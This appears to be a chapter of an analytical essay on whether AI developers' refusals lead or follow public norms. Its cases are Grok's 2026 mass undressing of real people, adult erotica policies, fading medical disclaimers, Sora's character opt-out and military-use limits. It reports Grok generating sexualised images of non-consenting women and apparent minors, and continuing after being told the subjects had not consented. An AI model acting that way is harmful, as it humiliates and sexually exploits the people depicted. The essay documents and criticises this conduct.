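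The people in the photographs had seldom called on Grok themselves. For *Grok Unleashed*, AI Forensics' first report, Bouchaud (2026) collected 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok between 25 December and 1 January. About 95% were replies, and in 97.5% of those the person calling on Grok had not written the original post. These figures include ordinary questions to Grok. About a quarter or more of the posts asked for an image, though the later policy brief wrongly describes all 50,000 as image requests. Bouchaud also collected 20,000 of the resulting images, which came from about 8,500 accounts, a tiny fraction of X's users.

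### Three counts and what they leave out

Three groups estimated how many of the pictures were sexual. All used AI models to sort the images, with some checking by hand.

| Count | Period | Images examined | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bouchaud, for AI Forensics | 25 December to 1 January | 20,000 | 53% showed someone in minimal clothing |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | 29 December to 8 January | 20,000, drawn at random from 4.6 million | 65% sexualised, or about 3 million in all |
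| Conger and colleagues | 31 December to 8 January | 525,000, all from 1 to 7 January | At least 41% showed sexualised women, or 1.8 million in all |

The shares differ largely because they are based on different definitions. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that Musk sued in 2023 over its research on X, counted men, women and children, and treated swimwear, underwear and sexual poses as sexualised. The *Times* counted only women.

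None of the three counts measured consent. As The Independent notes, the Center did not examine the original photographs or the requests, so it could not tell whether Grok had undressed somebody, whether the picture was already sexual, or whether the person had agreed. Some users asked for pictures of themselves, as Musk apparently did. The 3 million is therefore an estimate of sexualised images, and nobody knows how many showed people who objected. The number was surely still large. If only one in twenty of the *Times*'s 1.8 million images was non-consensual, Grok posted 90,000 such images in nine days. Mr. Deepfakes, one of the biggest forums for such material, hosted 43,000 videos at its peak in 2023, though a video takes more effort to make than a picture.

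The figures for children rest on far fewer images. The Center found 101 sexualised images of children in its sample, from which it estimated a total of about 23,000. Sampling error alone means the true figure could be anywhere between about 19,000 and 28,000, before allowing for mistakes in judging age. Bouchaud's sample, which came mostly from before the peak, included 30 images of girls or young women who looked 18 or younger and wore minimal clothing. Musk's statement that he was "not aware of any naked underage images generated by Grok" does not contradict either count, because neither was limited to nudity.

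### From a paywall to a European ban

X first restricted the feature on 8 or 9 January by limiting image generation on the network to paying subscribers. AI Forensics reported that verified accounts, which are mostly paid, made 22% of the images before the change and nearly all of them afterwards. Liz Kendall, the British technology secretary, called this "monetizing abuse", according to Crowell & Moring's *UK regulators move to curb AI nudification tools*.

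On 14 January X went further, announcing that the Grok account would no longer edit images of real people into revealing clothing such as bikinis, including for paying users (DW printed the statement). Users could still generate new images of people in revealing clothing, except in places "where it's illegal". The share of Grok's images on X that showed people in minimal clothing had already fallen from about half at the turn of the year to below 10% on 13 and 14 January, so xAI had probably changed something before the announcement. Conger and colleagues found that the new limits did not cover Grok's separate app and website, where users could still make sexual content in private.

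Governments reacted within days. French authorities opened an investigation on 2 January, and the European Commission ordered X to keep its internal documents about Grok until the end of 2026. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok. California's attorney general began an investigation on 14 January, and the Commission opened its own on 26 January. Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom (2026), opened a formal investigation on 12 January into whether X had done enough to protect people from illegal content. Ofcom can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide revenue.

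Britain's Online Safety Act did not cover every use of Grok. Ofcom (2026) explained in February that the Act applies to what users share with one another and what search services return. An image that someone makes alone with a chatbot generally falls outside the Act unless it is pornographic, in which case the service's main duty is to check the user's age. Ofcom therefore could not investigate illegal images made with the standalone Grok service, where xAI had restricted users least.

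In early February, Reuters reporters found that Grok still made sexualised pictures even when they told it the subjects had not consented. In June, *WIRED* reviewed hundreds of public links to pictures and videos from Grok Imagine, xAI's image and video generator. Dozens led to sexualised deepfakes of women, including celebrities and an American politician, according to a summary titled *WIRED finds Grok Imagine hosting nonconsensual sexual deepfakes*. xAI then took down the links the magazine had found (IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026)).

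By the autumn no major regulator had ruled on the case. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), last updated on 14 October, shows the case still open after nine months. Ofcom had found that accounts without an age check could sometimes see pornography on X. X fixed this, and Ofcom narrowed the investigation to illegal content. It was still gathering evidence and had not reached a provisional finding. The European Commission's case was also undecided on 3 December, when Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, called it a critical test of how the act works in practice. The act requires X to assess the risks of its service every year, and Vergnolle found that none of X's three reports had assessed Grok.

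A British court may have to decide who is responsible for such images. Jess Asato, a Labour member of Parliament who had criticised Musk and Grok, sued xAI in June 2026 over sexualised images of her, including a video of her "being chloroformed and prepared for ...". In July she asked for an order requiring permanent safeguards (Stanciuc (2026), in *UK MP asks High Court to force xAI to stop Grok*). The company, now part of SpaceX and renamed SpaceXSI, filed its defence on 29 October and denies liability.

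Since 2 December 2026 the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that generate realistic images of an identifiable person's "intimate parts", or of that person in sexually explicit activity, without the person's explicit consent. It also bans systems that generate child sexual abuse material. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, 2026). According to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on 'nudification' apps* (2026), the agreed ban covers tools built to make such images and any system sold without reasonable safety measures to prevent them. A general chatbot that undresses people in images on request can therefore break the law even if its developer never advertised that use.

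The wording may miss much of what happened in January. Many of Grok's pictures showed women in bikinis or underwear, and such pictures do not obviously show "intimate parts". AI Forensics had complained that laws focus on sexually explicit material, even though a picture that removes a Muslim woman's hijab can also humiliate her. Regulators and courts will have to decide what "intimate parts" covers, for example whether it includes those visible through transparent clothing.

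### What xAI disputed

The norm against generating sexualised images of real people did well by Deitelhoff and Zimmermann's main test of a stable norm, which is whether people still recognise violations as violations. The European Commission called Grok's images "illegal" and "appalling", and Indonesia's digital minister called such deepfakes a serious violation of human rights (Sky News' *Elon Musk says backlash to AI chatbot deepfake images is 'excuse'* (2026)).

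The American government was the most likely to take Musk's side. A State Department official warned on 13 January that "nothing is off the table" if Britain restricted free speech, according to Taylor Wessing's *Ofcom investigates X's Grok as scrutiny of deepfakes and nudification tools increases* (2026). Yet the British deputy prime minister, David Lammy, said that Vice-President JD Vance had agreed in conversation that sexualised deepfakes were "entirely unacceptable". The two statements are compatible if the Americans objected to a British regulator punishing an American company rather than to the norm against such images.

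X did not defend the images either. It said it had "zero tolerance" for child sexual exploitation, non-consensual nudity and unwanted sexual content. A post from the Grok account admitted "lapses in safeguards" (Fatimah (2026), in *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images*). This is weak evidence of what the company thought, because Grok is a chatbot and writes what people ask it to.

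Musk and his companies made several other arguments over the year, most of them about how the norm was applied rather than whether it was valid. One was that users were responsible. Musk said on 3 January that people who used Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as if they had uploaded it, and in July xAI sued an American man it accused of using Grok to make child sexual abuse material. To argue this is to accept that the act is wrong but deny that the toolmaker committed it. Musk and his companies also argued that rival chatbots could edit images in the same way and that Britain was singling out X (Fortune, 2026). This is a complaint about unfair enforcement, and such complaints have turned governments against whole norms.

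The censorship argument came closest to disputing the norm's validity. Musk wrote that his critics "want any excuse for censorship" and shared AI images of the British prime minister, Keir Starmer, in a bikini (STV News' *Musk claims outcry over Grok deepfakes is an 'excuse for censorship'*). If free speech covers putting someone in a bikini without asking, then consent doesn't matter and there is no norm to apply. But Musk regarded the pictures as non-sexual, so he may have been disputing only whether a bikini image counts as sexualised. *Grok, 'Censorship,' & the Collapse of Accountability* (DiResta and Szóka, 2026) argues that the rhetoric served to obscure any ethical responsibility for the harm.

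The company's defence against Asato shows that an argument about how a norm applies can be broad enough to leave little of the norm. Its lawyers say it removed the chloroform video and other images that broke its terms. They argue that sensible viewers would see the images it left up as "AI-generated, fictitious and implausible", so Asato had no reasonable expectation of privacy (Claims Journal's *Musk's SpaceXSI Denies Liability in UK Lawmaker's Over Grok Images Suit* (2026), a Reuters report). But any picture that Grok posts from its own account is recognisably AI-made. If the court accepts the argument in general terms, privacy law would protect people mainly from convincing fakes and would allow humiliating pictures that nobody believes are real. Lawyers use whatever argument might win, so the defence is not a statement of what the company thinks people ought to do, but the judgment would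 still set a rule for other developers.

There is evidence that the public would not accept that distinction. In experiments published in 2021, the legal scholars Matthew Kugler and Carly Pace found that Americans considered pornographic deepfakes of real people extremely harmful and mostly wanted to criminalise making them. Labelling the videos as fictional did not make them seem less wrong, although it did help with other kinds of deepfake.

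xAI's conduct was more permissive than its statements. A company that thought the images wrong would hardly have sold access to the feature for a week, limited some of its restrictions to places where the images were illegal, or left its app and website alone. Panke and Petersohn, who think norms die when breaches go unpunished, would look at this record and at the lack of any ruling from Ofcom or the Commission. X did pay some price in blocked access, investigations and bad publicity. It also gained, at least briefly. Its head of product, Nikita Bier, announced on 6 January that the previous days had brought the highest engagement in the company's history, without mentioning the images.

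### Whether rivals followed

The best evidence that the refusal survived Grok's breach is that no other large developer appears to have announced that it would undress real people on request, although X had just shown how much traffic the feature could attract. Clearview AI was almost unknown when it broke the large firms' refusal to identify strangers by their faces. Grok broke this refusal on one of the world's biggest social networks, and the other firms still held to it.

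The refusal was never as complete as the companies' policies suggested. *WIRED* reported in December 2025, before the worst of the Grok episode, that people were using Google's and OpenAI's chatbots to turn photographs of clothed women into bikini pictures, so Musk's complaint about double standards had some basis. But DiResta and Szóka describe Grok's images as far more explicit than those of the average accessible model. Google and OpenAI also did not automatically post the images under the woman's own photograph, and both companies treated such images as violations of their policies.

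Rivals may have kept refusing for reasons other than agreement with the norm. Since May 2025 an American law, the Take It Down Act, has made it a crime to publish intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, including AI-made ones. A cautious legal department would have advised against copying Grok whatever its colleagues thought. Each firm had also just seen xAI investigated on several continents. One way to tell whether developers refuse out of conviction or caution would be to see what they allow where no law forbids these images. X restricted some images only "where it's illegal", which suggests that xAI was following the law, at least for those images.

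Nobody seems to have measured whether regular X users became more tolerant of the images. If defaults set norms, we would expect them to have done so, since for about two weeks they saw thousands of others treating them as a joke. A survey comparing heavy X users with similar people who rarely visit the site, in January and again a year later, could have tested this. Users took up the feature quickly, but that shows only that a permissive default can change behaviour very quickly.

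### A norm older than the refusals

The refusals may have survived because they reflected a norm that never depended on developers. The evidence for this is nearly conclusive for images of children. England banned making and distributing indecent photographs of children in 1978, and in 1994 it extended the ban to "pseudo-photographs", images that look like photographs but were made another way, such as on a computer. That was almost thirty years before anyone could type a request into an image generator. A developer that refuses to make such material is obeying a law that nearly everyone already supports.

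For adults, the legal history is less clear-cut. In 2015 England made it a crime to share private sexual photographs in order to cause distress, but the law left out pictures that were sexual only because someone had altered them. People had used image-editing software for decades to paste celebrities' faces onto naked bodies, and few places treated this as a crime. Virginia extended its law to deepfakes in 2019. England made it illegal to share altered sexual images from January 2024, and to create or request them from 6 February 2026. So the legal norm spread from real photographs to fakes in roughly the same years that large developers were writing their refusals.

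People condemned sexualised fakes of real people before large developers had a product that could make them, so the developers' refusals can't have created the norm. Kugler and Pace ran their experiments before the first popular image generators appeared in 2022, and DeepNude's creator had already backed down in 2019. This favours the second position, that norms form independently of what developers allow. But opinion about fakes may have grown out of the older rule against sharing real intimate photographs, as campaigners and victims argued that the harm was much the same.

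Refusals by xAI's rivals still made it easier for European lawmakers to demand safeguards, though lawmakers did not need those refusals to know that undressing people was wrong. *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (Kitson, 2026) lists safe prompt design and abuse detection among the measures that would count as safeguards. If every large image generator had undressed people since 2022, xAI could have argued that nobody knew how to prevent it. Several competitors already prevented it most of the time, so a regulator can compare a company's safeguards with theirs. The middle position would treat this as law taking up a common default, although lawmakers were responding to the developer that broke it.

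The controversy may also have made the norm more precise. Before January, a company could have claimed that a bikini picture was not an intimate image. Afterwards, X barred the Grok account from editing real people into bikinis, everywhere and for all users. That restriction's survival will depend partly on regulators, since the wording of the European ban does not clearly require it.

### Erotic text for consenting adults

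Developers have also commonly refused to write erotica, but people dispute whether this rule should exist. A sexual story about invented adults has no victim, and ordinary bookshops sell similar novels. Keck and Sikkink observed that norms spread best when they protect vulnerable people from bodily harm, which suggests that the norm behind this refusal will be weaker.

The maker of the chatbot Replika removed erotic role-play in February 2023, shortly after the Italian data protection authority acted against the service over risks to minors. Many users protested that the company had changed the personality of a companion they were attached to, and within weeks it restored the feature for people who had signed up before the change. These users had not come to see erotic conversation as wrong when the chatbot stopped offering it. But they had chosen Replika partly for that purpose, and other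 people may have approved of the removal.

OpenAI moved towards allowing erotica in stages. In May 2024 it wrote in the first version of its Model Spec that it was exploring whether to provide sexual content in age-appropriate settings. On 14 October 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that ChatGPT would allow erotica for verified adults from December. He defended the plan by comparing it to age ratings for films and wrote that OpenAI was "not the elected moral police of the world". Altman was disputing the validity of the refusal, because he was saying that a company had no business imposing such a rule on adults. A company that had internalised the refusal would have treated the change as a lapse.

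The investor Mark Cuban predicted that parents would not trust the age checks, an objection about minors rather than adult erotica. Campaigners against pornography objected to sexual chatbots even for adults, arguing that simulated intimacy harms users. Other critics worried that lonely users would become dependent on a product that profits from their attention.

OpenAI postponed the mode from December to the first quarter of 2026, then delayed it again. In late March the *Financial Times* reported that the company had shelved it indefinitely. Press reports mentioned opposition from advisers, unease among investors, the difficulty of telling teenagers from adults, and a wish to concentrate on other products. If these accounts are right, OpenAI dropped the plan without abandoning Altman's argument for it. ChatGPT kept refusing after Altman had publicly rejected the reason for the refusal,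 so a company's defaults are not a reliable guide to its moral views.

Other developers chose differently. xAI had introduced animated companions in 2025, with "relationship levels" and daily streaks that unlock special clothing. A risk assessment by Common Sense Media (2026) criticises these features for encouraging dependence. Soon after Altman's announcement, Mustafa Suleyman said that Microsoft would not offer erotic chatbots. Google's guidelines for Gemini ruled out erotic content, and Anthropic's 2025 usage policy banned erotic chats.

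Companies split over erotic text much as they had over undressing real people, with several large ones on one side and xAI on the other, but the arguments were very different. X answered its critics by promising zero tolerance and blaming its users, while Altman told critics that adults should decide for themselves. Counting which products refuse a request would miss this difference, which probably matters more than the count for whether a refusal lasts. If OpenAI revives its adult mode, it will have to convince people that it can keep children out, but few will accuse it of breaking a promise that other developers are bound to keep.

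## Do developers lead public norms or follow them? Medical advice, copyrighted characters and military use

If developers lead public norms, their products should change before people's judgement does, and if they follow, afterwards. A company may also reverse a rule to satisfy a large customer or avoid a lawsuit while public opinion stays the same. Since 2022 developers have dropped most of the warnings from medical answers, tried and abandoned a permissive rule on copyrighted characters, and loosened their limits on military work, with different people pressing for each change.

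### Warnings in medical answers

Early chatbots often reminded people who asked about their health that they were talking to an AI, not a doctor. Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, measured how far newer models had dropped this warning. They collected 500 questions that patients type into search engines, about symptoms, emergencies, medicines, mental health and test results, and put each one three times to models from five companies. They counted an answer as containing a warning only if the model said that it was not a medical professional or not qualified to advise. Telling the user to see a doctor did not count.

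| Year of the model's release | Answers with a warning |
|---|---|
| 2022 | 26.3% |
| 2023 | 12.4% |
| 2024 | 7.5% |
| 2025 | 0.97% |

The figure for 2022 comes from a single model, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, which gave warnings in 81% of its answers about mental health and almost none of its answers about medicines. The researchers ran every test in early 2025, so the table compares older and newer models and doesn't show what users saw in 2022. They reached the models through the interface that programmers use, whereas ChatGPT's website shows a standing reminder that it can make mistakes. Still, warnings became rarer at several companies. Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash gave a warning in 57% of its answers and its successor in 2%, while OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and xAI's Grok 3 gave none.

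Sharma and colleagues also showed the models mammograms, chest X-rays and photographs of skin conditions, and reported that warnings fell from 19.6% of answers in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025. The 2025 figure doesn't match their results for individual models. Gemini 2.0 Flash gave a warning for 69% of the chest X-rays and about a quarter of the other images, which would put the average for the four 2025 models at about 10%. Warnings on medical images became rarer, but Google's model still gave many.

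No company seems to have announced that it was dropping the warnings, and Sharma and colleagues could not see what had changed inside the models. They found that models that read the images more accurately gave fewer warnings, so developers may have thought the warnings less necessary. Training may also have removed them without anyone deciding to, if the people who rate answers prefer direct ones.

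Models still commonly advise people to see a professional. *Curbside Chatbots* (2026) audited 41 models using 35,055 answers about mental health treatment. Of these answers, 85% recommended consulting a professional and 11% said the model was not qualified to give medical advice. The recommendation to see a professional appeared in 95% of answers to patients and carers but only 66% of answers to clinicians. A rule that a chatbot should not replace a doctor therefore still affects what patients are likely to read, even though 21 of the 41 models hardly ever described their own limits.

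OpenAI's written rules are stricter than its product. Its *Usage Policies* forbid using its services to provide tailored advice that requires a licence, such as medical advice, without involving a licensed professional. When OpenAI reissued the policies in October 2025, people on LinkedIn took this to mean ChatGPT would stop answering medical and legal questions. OpenAI replied that the model's behaviour had not changed, and The Decoder, a technology news site, found the licence rule in earlier versions. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice* (2025) interpreted the wording as protection against lawsuits. The policy and the chatbot could have led people to opposite conclusions about OpenAI's view of medical advice.

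### Did the public change first?

In December 2022, weeks after ChatGPT's release, the Pew Research Center found that 60% of Americans would be uncomfortable if their own doctor relied on AI to diagnose disease and recommend treatment. This is the closest thing to a baseline, although the question was about doctors' use of AI, not chatbots.

KFF, an American health policy research organisation, found in June 2024 that 17% of adults used chatbots at least monthly for health information, and that 56% were not confident they could tell true from false in what chatbots told them. By May 2026, according to KFF (2026), 29% used them at least monthly for health information, and 44% lacked confidence in their ability to judge health information from AI. The two confidence questions differ slightly, since the earlier one covered information of any kind.

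The warnings therefore mostly disappeared before the growth in use that KFF recorded. Models released in 2023 already included them in only about one answer in eight. But their disappearance may not have caused the growth. *The Transparency Trap* (2026) reports that attaching disclaimers to passages of medical, financial and AI-generated advice did little to reduce people's trust, and that the disclaimers' position on the page made no significant difference. People trusted the medical passages most. If warnings have so little effect, removing them probably didn't persuade many people to start asking medical questions.

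Most people who asked chatbots about their health wanted quick advice, according to KFF's *1 in 3 Adults Are Turning to AI Chatbots for Health Information* (2026), and about one in five said that cost or difficulty in seeing a doctor was a major reason. Texas 2036's *AI is reshaping how some Americans get health information*, which cites the same poll, adds that 65% of users said they did so partly because the information seemed as reliable as a health care provider's. The quality of the answers and the price of a doctor's appointment would explain much of the rise in use even if every model had kept its warnings.

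Users also changed the product. In January 2026, OpenAI added a separate health section to ChatGPT that could use people's medical records. More than 70% of the people testing it kept discussing their health in the ordinary chat window, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI makes Health in ChatGPT widely available, moving deeper into consumer health*. OpenAI redesigned the feature so that, with permission, ChatGPT could use the records in any conversation. By then, more than 300 million people a week were asking ChatGPT about health, up from 230 million in January. Telephone companies had similarly stopped telling customers to keep calls short after it became clear that customers would keep making long ones.

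None of this shows that people approve, because KFF asked only about use and confidence. In KFF's May 2026 poll, 71% of adults said they used AI for health information never or only occasionally. A man in Florida has sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT's advice delayed his treatment for a life-threatening blood clot in the lung. He wants a court to stop the health feature until independent evaluators find it safe. OpenAI responded that many people lack timely access to a doctor and that its product is not meant for diagnosis or treatment. If he wins, courts may make developers restore some of the caution they removed.

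### Copyrighted characters and real people's faces

OpenAI has loosened its rules on images more openly. In March 2025 it put a new image generator into ChatGPT, and users posted huge numbers of pictures on social networks in the style of Studio Ghibli, the Japanese animation company. Joanne Jang, who then led OpenAI's work on model behaviour, said the company was moving from blanket refusals towards preventing real-world harm. ChatGPT would now draw public figures unless they asked to be left out. It would copy a studio's style but still not a living artist's. Many artists protested, but OpenAI largely kept the new rules.

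Six months later, at the end of September 2025, OpenAI tried a similar rule on companies that were better able to fight back. It released Sora 2, a video generator, with an app for sharing the results, and told talent agencies and film studios that their characters could appear in users' videos unless they opted out. Owners could not opt out for all their work at once. According to *OpenAI’s “Sora” Sparks Copyright and Fair Use Debate* (2025), they had to ask OpenAI to block particular characters or report particular videos.

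Sora had the opposite default for living people. It would not make videos of recognisable public figures without their consent, and users could decide who was allowed to put them in a video, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Is Going To Let Copyright Holders Opt Out of Sora 2*. OpenAI's treatment of characters, which left the work of opting out to copyright owners, also seemed inconsistent with what it had told governments. eWeek's *OpenAI’s Sora 2 Will Not Recreate Your Copyrighted Character* reports that when lawmakers considered letting copyright owners opt out of AI training, the company objected that this would be hard to implement.

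Users liked the permissive rule, and they put Ronald McDonald in a dating show and made SpongeBob SquarePants a dictator giving a speech. Cartoon Brew, which covers the animation industry, reported that agencies and studios advised their clients to opt out and that legal experts predicted lawsuits. Mark Lemley, a copyright scholar at Stanford, told CNBC that many of the videos would infringe copyright (*AI Sam Altman and the Sora copyright gamble*, 2025). The threat of lawsuits was credible because Disney and Universal had sued the image generator Midjourney that June.

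Altman gave way on 3 October, within days of the launch. He promised copyright owners finer control, "similar to the opt-in model for likeness", and a share of revenue for those who wanted people to use their characters. ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2025), a blog about AI and copyright, suggested that OpenAI had planned the sequence for publicity. Outsiders can't check that, but if it is true, the company never expected its original rule to last.

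OpenAI had made no such provision for the dead. After users made insulting videos of Martin Luther King Jr., his estate asked OpenAI to stop Sora from depicting him. OpenAI did so in mid-October and let representatives of other recently deceased public figures make the same request. In December Disney agreed to invest $1 billion in OpenAI and to license more than 200 characters to Sora, excluding actors' faces and voices. The arrangement did not last, because OpenAI announced in March 2026 that it would close Sora. Axios' *What OpenAI's erotica retreat really means* (2026) describes OpenAI as giving up risky consumer features that month to focus on business customers.

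Rights holders forced this reversal too quickly for public opinion to have played much part. The rule they defended was much older than Sora, since copyright law generally requires people to ask before using someone else's character, but they did have to settle how it applied. Studios have long tolerated fans who draw their characters for one another, and Altman described the videos as a kind of interactive fan fiction. The studios replied that a company selling a tool for making such videos is in a different position from a fan, and most fans probably never had to take a side.

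Sora's experience apparently did not persuade ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, to start with a stricter default. In February 2026 it released a video generator called Seedance 2.0, and users soon posted a realistic generated video of Tom Cruise fighting Brad Pitt. Disney sent a legal demand, Hollywood's trade association protested, and ByteDance promised stronger safeguards. If each new company strengthens its safeguards only after being threatened, protection depends on owners having the money to make threats, which an illustrator whose style a generator copies usually lacks.

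### Developers and military work

In 2018 about 4,000 Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used Google's AI to analyse drone footage. Google let the contract lapse and published principles that ruled out building weapons or surveillance that violated international norms. OpenAI's usage policy later banned "military and warfare" uses. Google, OpenAI and Meta later relaxed their rules over about a year.

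| Date | Developer | Change |
|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | OpenAI | Deleted the ban on military uses but kept the ban on developing or using weapons |
| November 2024 | Meta | Let American defence agencies use its Llama models, whose licence barred military use |
| February 2025 | Google | Removed its pledge not to build weapons or certain surveillance tools |

OpenAI said it wanted to permit work such as cybersecurity, on which it was already cooperating with the Pentagon's research agency. Google's leaders wrote that democracies should lead AI development amid growing global competition. The companies also had money to gain. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each.

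Anthropic had relaxed its rules too. *The Claude 3 Model Family* (2024) listed surveillance and law enforcement among the uses that Anthropic's policy prohibited. A few months later the company began making exceptions for selected government agencies, for example to analyse foreign intelligence. By early 2026 it was defending only two limits against the Department of Defense (which the Trump administration calls the Department of War), one on mass surveillance of Americans and one on fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a person deciding.

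The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for "all lawful purposes" (Axios, *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026) and would not accept limits from a private contractor (The Week, *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight*). When Anthropic refused to give way, President Trump and Defense Secretary Hegseth declared the company a risk to the national security supply chain. They also ordered every federal agency to stop using its products permanently and forbade defence contractors to do any business with it, even outside military work. These measures date from 27 February and 3 March. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes the government's record justifying them as "slim".

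Judge Rita Lin suspended the Pentagon's measures against Anthropic in March. The Pentagon had recorded the company's hostility in the press as the reason for designating it a supply chain risk, and Lin called this "classic illegal First Amendment retaliation", according to the Washington Examiner's *Judge blocks Pentagon’s punitive measures against ‘supply chain risk’ Anthropic*. In late August she ruled for Anthropic on its free speech, due process and administrative law claims, and wrote that the government had wanted to make a public example of the company (Fortune, 2026). Axios expected the government to appeal, and Anthropic was still fighting a separate designation in another court.

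Lin also wrote that the department is free to choose its AI supplier, according to MeriTalk, a site covering government technology. The ruling therefore protects a company from punishment for refusing in public, but it doesn't oblige anyone to honour the two limits, and the Pentagon can buy from a developer without them.

### Is this norm erosion?

Most of the companies that supported the broadest of the old rules, that AI companies should stay out of military work, no longer do. Few of them now treat a defence contract as something to apologise for, and their leaders have openly argued that refusing such work was a mistake. By the test described earlier, a norm is dying once people stop calling violations of it violations, so this one appears to be eroding among developers.

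It is less clear that the public ever held a norm against military AI. In a 2018 survey by the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, 30% of respondents wanted the United States to develop AI for warfare and 39% did not. When asked to suppose that adversaries were already doing so, 45% were in favour and 25% against. Google's 2025 argument about global competition would probably have appealed to many of those respondents. The employees who organised the protests held the norm, and Google followed them for a while.

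Opposition to autonomous weapons is broader. In an Ipsos poll of 28 countries published in early 2021, 61% opposed using weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention, the same share as in a similar poll two years earlier. Campaigners against the weapons commissioned the polls, and most respondents had probably thought little about the subject. Even so, on this question the public was closer to Anthropic's position than to a rule allowing "all lawful purposes".

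The Pentagon's spokesman said the department had no interest in the uses Anthropic refused to allow: mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, and autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that autonomous weapons might one day prove necessary but that current AI was too unreliable. The two sides were mostly arguing about who decides where the limit lies. In Deitelhoff and Zimmermann's terms, this was a dispute over application, which can leave a norm intact. It fits that category awkwardly, though, because the department rejected the only body outside government that was trying to enforce the limit.

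Anthropic's refusal won support outside the company. Hundreds of employees at Google and OpenAI signed a letter supporting the same two limits, and Claude reached the top of Apple's US chart of free apps. OpenAI had announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the measures against Anthropic, and said that it too excluded mass domestic surveillance and directing autonomous weapons. After users and staff objected that the terms were loose, Altman conceded that the deal had looked "opportunistic and sloppy" and had the surveillance clause tightened. OpenAI thus adopted something close to Anthropic's limits, partly because customers demanded it, as the middle position predicts. But the agreement covers classified work, so neither customers nor journalists can check whether anyone keeps to it. According to press reports, xAI had already accepted the Pentagon's terms, and the department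 needs only one willing supplier.

It is unclear whether the public supports companies setting such limits. Anthropic (2026) published a survey of nearly 52,000 Americans that YouGov conducted in November and December 2025, shortly before the dispute. Surveillance was among the five most common fears about AI. Only 15% trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used, the lowest figure for any institution in the survey, while 20% trusted the federal government and 43% trusted independent experts. Respondents could fear government surveillance and still not want a company to be responsible for preventing it.

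### Asking the public to help write the rules

Some people think developers' defaults merely reflect what the public already wants. The most direct evidence on this comes from the two companies that asked the public about their models' rules and then published what they did with the answers.

In 2023 Anthropic and the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project invited about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot. Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI* reports that participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The organisers removed unsuitable and duplicate statements, kept those with support in both opinion groups that emerged, and reworded them as training principles. About half of the ideas in these principles overlapped with the rules Anthropic's staff had written. The public's version put more weight on objectivity and on access for disabled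 people, and it tended to describe good behaviour where Anthropic's described bad behaviour to avoid. The proposal that "AI should not give advice" failed for lack of support.

Anthropic trained two small models, one on each set of rules. Users found them equally helpful and harmless, and the model trained on the public's rules showed less bias on a test of stereotypes. The effect on the actual product was slight. In 2024 Anthropic added one principle to Claude's rules, about being understanding of and accessible to people with disabilities, and left most of the others unchanged. The participants also did not fully represent the public. Anthropic accepted only people who had recently discussed and read about generative AI, because others had sent in off-topic remarks during a pilot.

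Anthropic replaced those rules in January 2026 with *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), a long document that lists several Claude models among its authors. Its acknowledgments include Anthropic colleagues and external reviewers. ITPro's *What Anthropic's constitution changes mean for the future of Claude* reports that the company consulted experts in law, psychology, philosophy and other fields. The survey of 52,000 Americans published that June included far more people than the 2023 exercise, but Anthropic announced no change to Claude's rules as a result.

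OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) came closer to the disputed cases. About 1,000 people in 19 countries each saw five to 20 sensitive requests and ranked four possible answers to each. OpenAI then had a model rank the same answers according to the Model Spec, its published rules, and the two sets of rankings agreed about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty and fairness but lower on political material, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience.

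The 80% figure is weaker evidence than it seems. OpenAI acknowledges that the model that ranked the answers had already been trained on data about human preferences, so some of the agreement may come from that training and not from the Model Spec. Participants also saw only English requests and answers that OpenAI had chosen.

In response to the disagreements, OpenAI accepted a clarification about political writing. The Model Spec had allowed "general persuasive political content", and the new wording, which OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025) sets out, allows content for a broad audience on any topic, including a particular politician or party. According to LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), OpenAI declined two things that many participants wanted: political messages tailored to particular groups or individuals, and erotica for consenting adults, which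 it put off for more research. It also said that it was less likely to adopt suggestions affecting its highest-level rules. Public input thus helped OpenAI clarify a rule it already had, but had less influence where people wanted a different rule.

In a follow-up, *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) turned the same participants' views into checklists of what a good answer to each request should do or avoid, with about 15,000 items in all. When new answers were scored against the checklists, people preferred the higher-scoring of two answers a little over 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The researchers suggest using the scores to find where a model departs from what people want, but warn that a higher score is not always better, because the crowd's wishes can conflict with safety or intellectual freedom. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of research that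 covers both companies' experiments, concludes that AI developers have explored such methods without meaningfully adopting them.

Developers therefore do not simply copy the opinions they collect. They more readily follow what people already do, as when OpenAI moved its health feature to where users already were. But there is a reasonable argument for not treating these rankings as instructions, because OpenAI's participants considered each request on its own, without necessarily weighing what would happen if a great many people made it. Someone may be happy for a chatbot to write a leaflet aimed at young renters in their own street, but OpenAI never asked participants whether they would want every campaign in the country to target millions of voters this way at once.
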